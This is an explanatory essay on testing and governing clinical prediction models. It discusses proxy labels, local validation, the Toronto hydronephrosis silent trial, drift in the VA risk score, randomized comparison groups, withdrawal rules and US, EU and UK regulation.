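The company's score predicts the cost of each patient's care over the next year. The visits are supposed to prevent emergencies, so cost is a proxy label. The score would miss people who are very ill but rarely get appointments, as Obermeyer's audit found. Reviewers can catch this in one meeting if they ask what the model predicts and which sick patients would have low costs. The hospitals ask the company to retrain the score to predict an emergency return to hospital or death within 30 days.

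Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, attribute the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model largely to the billing codes in its training data. This explanation is probably too simple, because the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Even so, a hospital that had asked in 2018 how the training data labeled sepsis would have had good reason to test the model before using it.

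The reviewers then sketch how past treatment shaped the records, drawing an arrow from each feature to any care it triggers and another from that care to the outcome. In these hospitals, heart failure patients who also have kidney disease have always had weekly visits from a kidney nurse. Only 10% of them return as emergencies, compared with 20% of the other heart failure patients, so the retrained score treats kidney disease as protective. If the hospitals used the score to assign visits, they would take them away from the patients the visits had kept well.

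This repeats the asthma error, and a test on past records would not reveal it. The hospitals decide to keep the kidney nurse's visits as they are and use the score only for patients the nurse does not visit.

*AI as an intervention* similarly advises starting from the patient outcome that needs to improve and working back to what the model should predict. However, a causal sketch includes only the care that somebody thinks of. For example, nobody on the pneumonia project had suspected the pattern for chest pain.

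### Testing on local patients

The company reports an AUC of 0.80 at other hospitals, but the AUC is 0.70 when the hospital group runs the score on its own patients from the previous year. Local validation like this can expose shortcuts that depended on another hospital's equipment or habits. The University of Michigan's test of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example.

Local validation won't reveal an error that is also in the local records. If the hospitals had kept cost as the label, the score might have predicted local costs very well even if it measured health poorly. The hospitals also need separate results for different groups of patients, since a good average can hide a group for whom the score is useless.

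### A silent trial that changed a model

The next check is a silent trial, in which the AI's output is hidden from staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto that exposed a complete failure.

Their model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases clear up on their own and others need surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation and a urinary catheter. The team hoped to use an early scan to identify the children who needed surgery and spare the others some of those tests.

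The model did well on images held back from its original collection. The team then ran it silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. Its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The researchers first suspected that differences between the patients explained the model's poor performance, since the children in the silent trial were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEG before passing them to the model, it recovered most of its performance. They retrained it with the added data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

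| Test of the image-only model | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images held back from the original collection | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The third row shows why the AUC alone was not enough. The model could rank kidneys again, but at the chosen cut-off it would still have flagged three out of four of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. Even in the last row, the model falsely flagged about 305 of the 636 unobstructed kidneys.

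A test on old images could not have found this fault, because those images were all JPEGs. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have seen a warning for every child. They would probably have noticed that quickly, but a file format that shifted the scores less could have misled them for much longer.

Kwong and colleagues also checked the final model by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal area. It caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group where it could be tested, which they take as support for its safety. But the second silent trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and only one in children with swelling on both sides, so catching all of them is weak evidence that the model is safe for those groups. They also report that the model cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys in every group, but the figure in their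 table for swelling on the left is 48%.

The silent trial did not test whether the label was a good measure of obstruction. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation, so the model learned to predict whether surgeons would operate. If surgeons operate too readily on some children, the model would repeat their decisions and be scored as correct.

### Smaller faults that silent trials have found

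*DEPLOYR* describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system. It reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, in which the models' AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One possible reason is that some inputs seemed to be available in the hospital's data warehouse but were missing when the models ran live. A silent trial can catch label leakage this way. In the invented example, the heart failure score uses a discharge code that clerks enter three days after the patient has gone home, so the code is present in every old record but blank on the day a nurse has to decide.

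A silent trial can also show that local patients differ from those in the test set. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 20.3% of the X-ray examinations in the test set were followed by deterioration within four days, compared with 10.1% in a silent trial in May and June 2020. If a model caught 80% of the patients who deteriorate and cleared 80% of those who don't, about half of its alarms would be right at the higher rate but only 31% at the lower one.

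*From compute to care* describes the launch of an early warning system on an academic hospital's general medicine wards. Silent testing and a phased launch revealed problems with the models and the flow of data, and the team made many changes before the full release. The team also planned what staff should do if the system stopped working.

The length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains. If 5% of patients have the outcome and the hospital wants to see 100 cases, it needs 2,000 patients. For a 30-day outcome, it must also wait a month after the last patient enters.

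Silent trials vary widely in their methods. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, reports that they have no formal guidance and that researchers describe them inconsistently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* adds that they have received less attention than model development or formal clinical studies. Melissa McCradden, who worked on the Toronto study, now leads a project to write guidelines. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, she says that silent trials should become mandatory.

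### The first patients

A silent trial can't show what happens when people act on the output, so the next step is a small release under supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful example. Google's chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 adults in Boston before their urgent care appointments and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm someone, became very distressed because of the chatbot, faced possible clinical harm or asked to stop.

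The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. But with only 100 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, or about 3,000 people in a service with 100,000 users. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether the chatbot sends people with emergencies home. It also left out pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people whose main language was not English. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have without the chatbot.

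These limits are reasonable for a first release, as long as nobody treats the result as evidence that the chatbot is safe for the people left out. The Kenyan trial of an LLM in primary care shows that a much larger study can include a comparison group.

### More false alarms at the Veterans Health Administration

After release, hospitals are supposed to monitor a model in case it gets worse. The clearest large example is the Care Assessment Needs score, used by the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs health care for American veterans. The score estimates each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In January 2019, the VA began using a version that developers had trained on records from 2016.

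Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the risk scores of more than 5 million veterans a year. They looked mainly at the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, a cut-off that several VA programmes use. By the end of the study there were 18,288 more false positives than at the start, while the AUC and overall accuracy stayed stable.

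| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All veterans who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Flagged veterans who went into hospital or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of all hospital stays and deaths that the score flagged | 48% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues describe this as a deterioration in the algorithm's performance, but the score found about the same share of cases as before (last row), which suggests another reading. Because the VA flags a fixed tenth of its patients, more of those flagged must be false positives when fewer people go into hospital or die. If the score had found exactly the same share in both years, the 18.3% would still have dropped to about 14.4%.

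Whatever the cause, one VA measure, which tracks how many high-risk veterans get palliative care, becomes less useful as the "high-risk" group includes more people at lower risk. The study also found that the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate for the patients at highest risk. But the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining the model might not help much if the main change was that fewer people went into hospital.

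Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, and there was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Hospital admission is also a proxy label for illness, and people avoided hospitals during the pandemic, so some of the "false positives" may have been veterans who were just as ill as the score predicted but stayed at home. Some of the change could also have come from flagged veterans getting extra care that kept them well. The VA data can't separate these explanations because there was no comparison group.

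### Keeping some patients for comparison

The heart failure score shows how a comparison group would help. Before launch, 30% of the patients with the highest scores had an emergency within 30 days. The score now flags 1,000 patients a year, but the nurses only have time to visit 900, so the hospitals draw lots to decide which 100 get the usual care without a visit. At the end of the year, they compare the two groups.

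| Emergencies among visited patients | Emergencies among unvisited patients | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | The score still works and the visits help |
| 20% | 20% | Flagged patients are now at lower risk and the visits don't help |
| 30% | 30% | The score still works but the visits don't help |

A hospital that monitored only the visited patients could not tell the first two rows apart. In both, it would see predictions of 30% and an outcome of 20%, and it might retrain a model that was working. The third row would look best because the predictions would match the outcomes, although the programme would be achieving nothing.

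The unvisited patients also give the hospitals clean data for retraining. But with a group of only 100, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so even the 10-point gap in the first row would barely be distinguishable from chance.

The lottery is easy to defend here because there aren't enough nurses for everyone. It would be much harder to defend if the score triggered a treatment that doctors knew saved lives. In that case, the hospitals could introduce the score at different sites in a random order and, until every site has it, compare the sites that have it with those that don't.

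### Incident reports and a rule for switching off

In the third year, the hospitals install a new laboratory system. It sends blanks for some kidney tests, and the score is calculated as if those results were normal. A nurse reports two very ill patients with low scores. The average figures for that month barely change, but an engineer who follows up on the report finds the missing tests.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that a report include the software version, the input, the output, what the user did next and, where possible, how many patients were exposed. The version matters because products change after release. In a 2026 analysis they cite, 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had software updates.

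Before launch, the hospitals agreed that a named doctor could switch the score off the same day if more than one patient got a dangerously low score for the same reason. Staff go back to choosing patients by referral, which they have kept running as a backup. The company offers a repair, but by then the visits no longer show a clear benefit over usual care, so the hospitals withdraw the score.

Good published accounts of medical AI models being withdrawn are hard to find. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations for ownership, feedback and retirement of models, but limited evidence of how organisations actually monitor, change and retire them. A withdrawal rule written in advance seems especially valuable, because after launch the people who chose the model have a reason to keep it.

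### What American hospitals report doing

Surveys suggest that most American hospitals using predictive models test at least some of them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey. The table covers hospitals that use predictive AI.

| | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
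|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

For each kind of check, only about 3–5% of hospitals said they did none. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, and one in five respondents could not say whether anyone had tested the models for bias.

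The figures also don't measure the quality of the tests. A hospital that checked the AUC against a cost label and one that ran a six-month silent trial would both count as having tested for accuracy. About half of the hospitals responded, and although the researchers adjusted for differences in size and type, hospitals with well-run programmes may have been more likely to respond.

Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that did were less likely to test it locally. 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. Most hospitals that used it had more than one group responsible for evaluating it, typically including a special committee or department heads.

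In 2025, the latest year with national figures, 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recorded consultations (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About a third had a chatbot for patients. The paper does not report on local testing.

The 69% includes models outside the record system. Only 57% of hospitals had predictive AI inside that system, compared with 71% in the 2024 survey. The lower figure probably doesn't mean that hospitals stopped using it, because the newer survey's researchers worded the question differently and counted "don't know" answers as not using AI, while the 2024 figure excluded them.

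A hospital's finances seem to affect whether it uses predictive AI. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely to use it, and hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 points less likely. Hospitals with Epic's record software were 21 points more likely to use it. A small hospital may therefore get ready-made models from its record-software vendor but lack the staff to check whether they work on its patients.

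### What American law requires

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. A new kind of device can take the De Novo route, which requires independent evidence that it is safe and effective. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that 510(k) lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, because the older device may never have been rigorously tested either. FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk AI. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a model, so that each planned update doesn't need a new review.

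The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from this review. Under the Act, software is not a device if it supports health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice. The heart failure score might or might not count as a device, depending on its design and how well it explains its output.

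Separate rules cover health-record software. Since January 2025, federally certified software of this kind has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it supplies, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include the tool's intended use, its training data, its known risks, and how its developers validated it and plan to monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

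The government has now repealed those requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published the repeal on 28 October 2026 as part of a wider rule known as HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 the old requirements still apply for a few more weeks. Landi reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) that the final version is much less sweeping than the one ONC proposed in December 2025.

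Hospitals can still demand the same facts when they sign a contract. A large hospital system has the bargaining power to get them, but a small independent hospital may not.

### Europe, Britain and consumer chatbots

In the European Union, the medical device regulation of 2017 requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for these devices, including controls on training data, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for those duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

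British law also treats much of this software as a medical device. NHS organisations that introduce health software must follow a safety standard, DCB0160, which requires a written case that the risks are acceptable. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial whose results the team used to choose the AI's settings and prepare the safety case. In September 2025, Britain's medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

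Consumer chatbots fit badly into all of these systems. In the United States and Europe, whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment, which helps to keep a general chatbot outside device law even if millions of people use it for both. A chatbot marketed as a way to diagnose chest pain would be much more likely to need review. The Cures Act exemption does not cover consumer chatbots, because it applies to software for professionals, not for patients.

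The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell users they are dealing with a machine. That would not have helped the people in Bean's experiment, who knew they were talking to a chatbot and still got poor results.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The best argument for lighter rules is that delay also hurts people. In Wu's NOHARM cases, every AI system did better than doing nothing. If the kidney model works, some infants will have painful examinations they don't need during each extra year of testing. Rules also cost money, and a small hospital that can't afford a long local trial may have to go without a useful tool.

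The American government has largely taken this side. In December 2025 it asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the new rule is projected to save $1.55 billion. The AI disclosures account for only part of that figure, which covers the whole rule, including the removal of 14 of 60 certification requirements. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record software companies that save money under the rule, expects several of the changes to benefit both developers and users.

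Supporters of stricter rules answer that buyers can't see the most dangerous faults. A hospital can compare prices and AUCs, but it can't discover a bad label unless the company discloses it. Patients can't avoid a model they have never heard of, and people rarely report injuries caused by a low risk score. Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out that new drugs need clinical trials before sale, while companies can be reimbursed for an AI device because it has FDA clearance, whether or not it improves patients' health.

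The argument from access also supports some stricter rules. If small hospitals can't test models themselves, one thorough test by a regulator or manufacturer is cheaper than hundreds of poor tests by hospitals. Hospitals would still need local checks, as the file format in Toronto shows, but these could be shorter.

The case for lighter rules seems strongest against slow and expensive requirements, such as a new outcome trial for every software update, and weakest against disclosure. A company already knows what its model predicts and which data it used, and a hospital needs those facts for the two easiest checks, the review of the label and the sketch of past treatment. Disclosure helps only if someone reads it, but removing it makes those checks harder even for hospitals that want to do them.

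Neither side has much evidence that governance itself reduces harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care organisations, many of them with limited use in practice. They say their own proposed checks still need testing. The Toronto trial shows that a check can find a serious fault before doctors see the output, but it doesn't show how many patients a general requirement would protect, or how many would lose out because a good model arrived late.

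A large health system could test the effects of silent trials by requiring them at a random half of its hospitals for two years. It could then compare harmful errors per thousand patients between the two groups, and measure how long each hospital waited for models that turned out to work.
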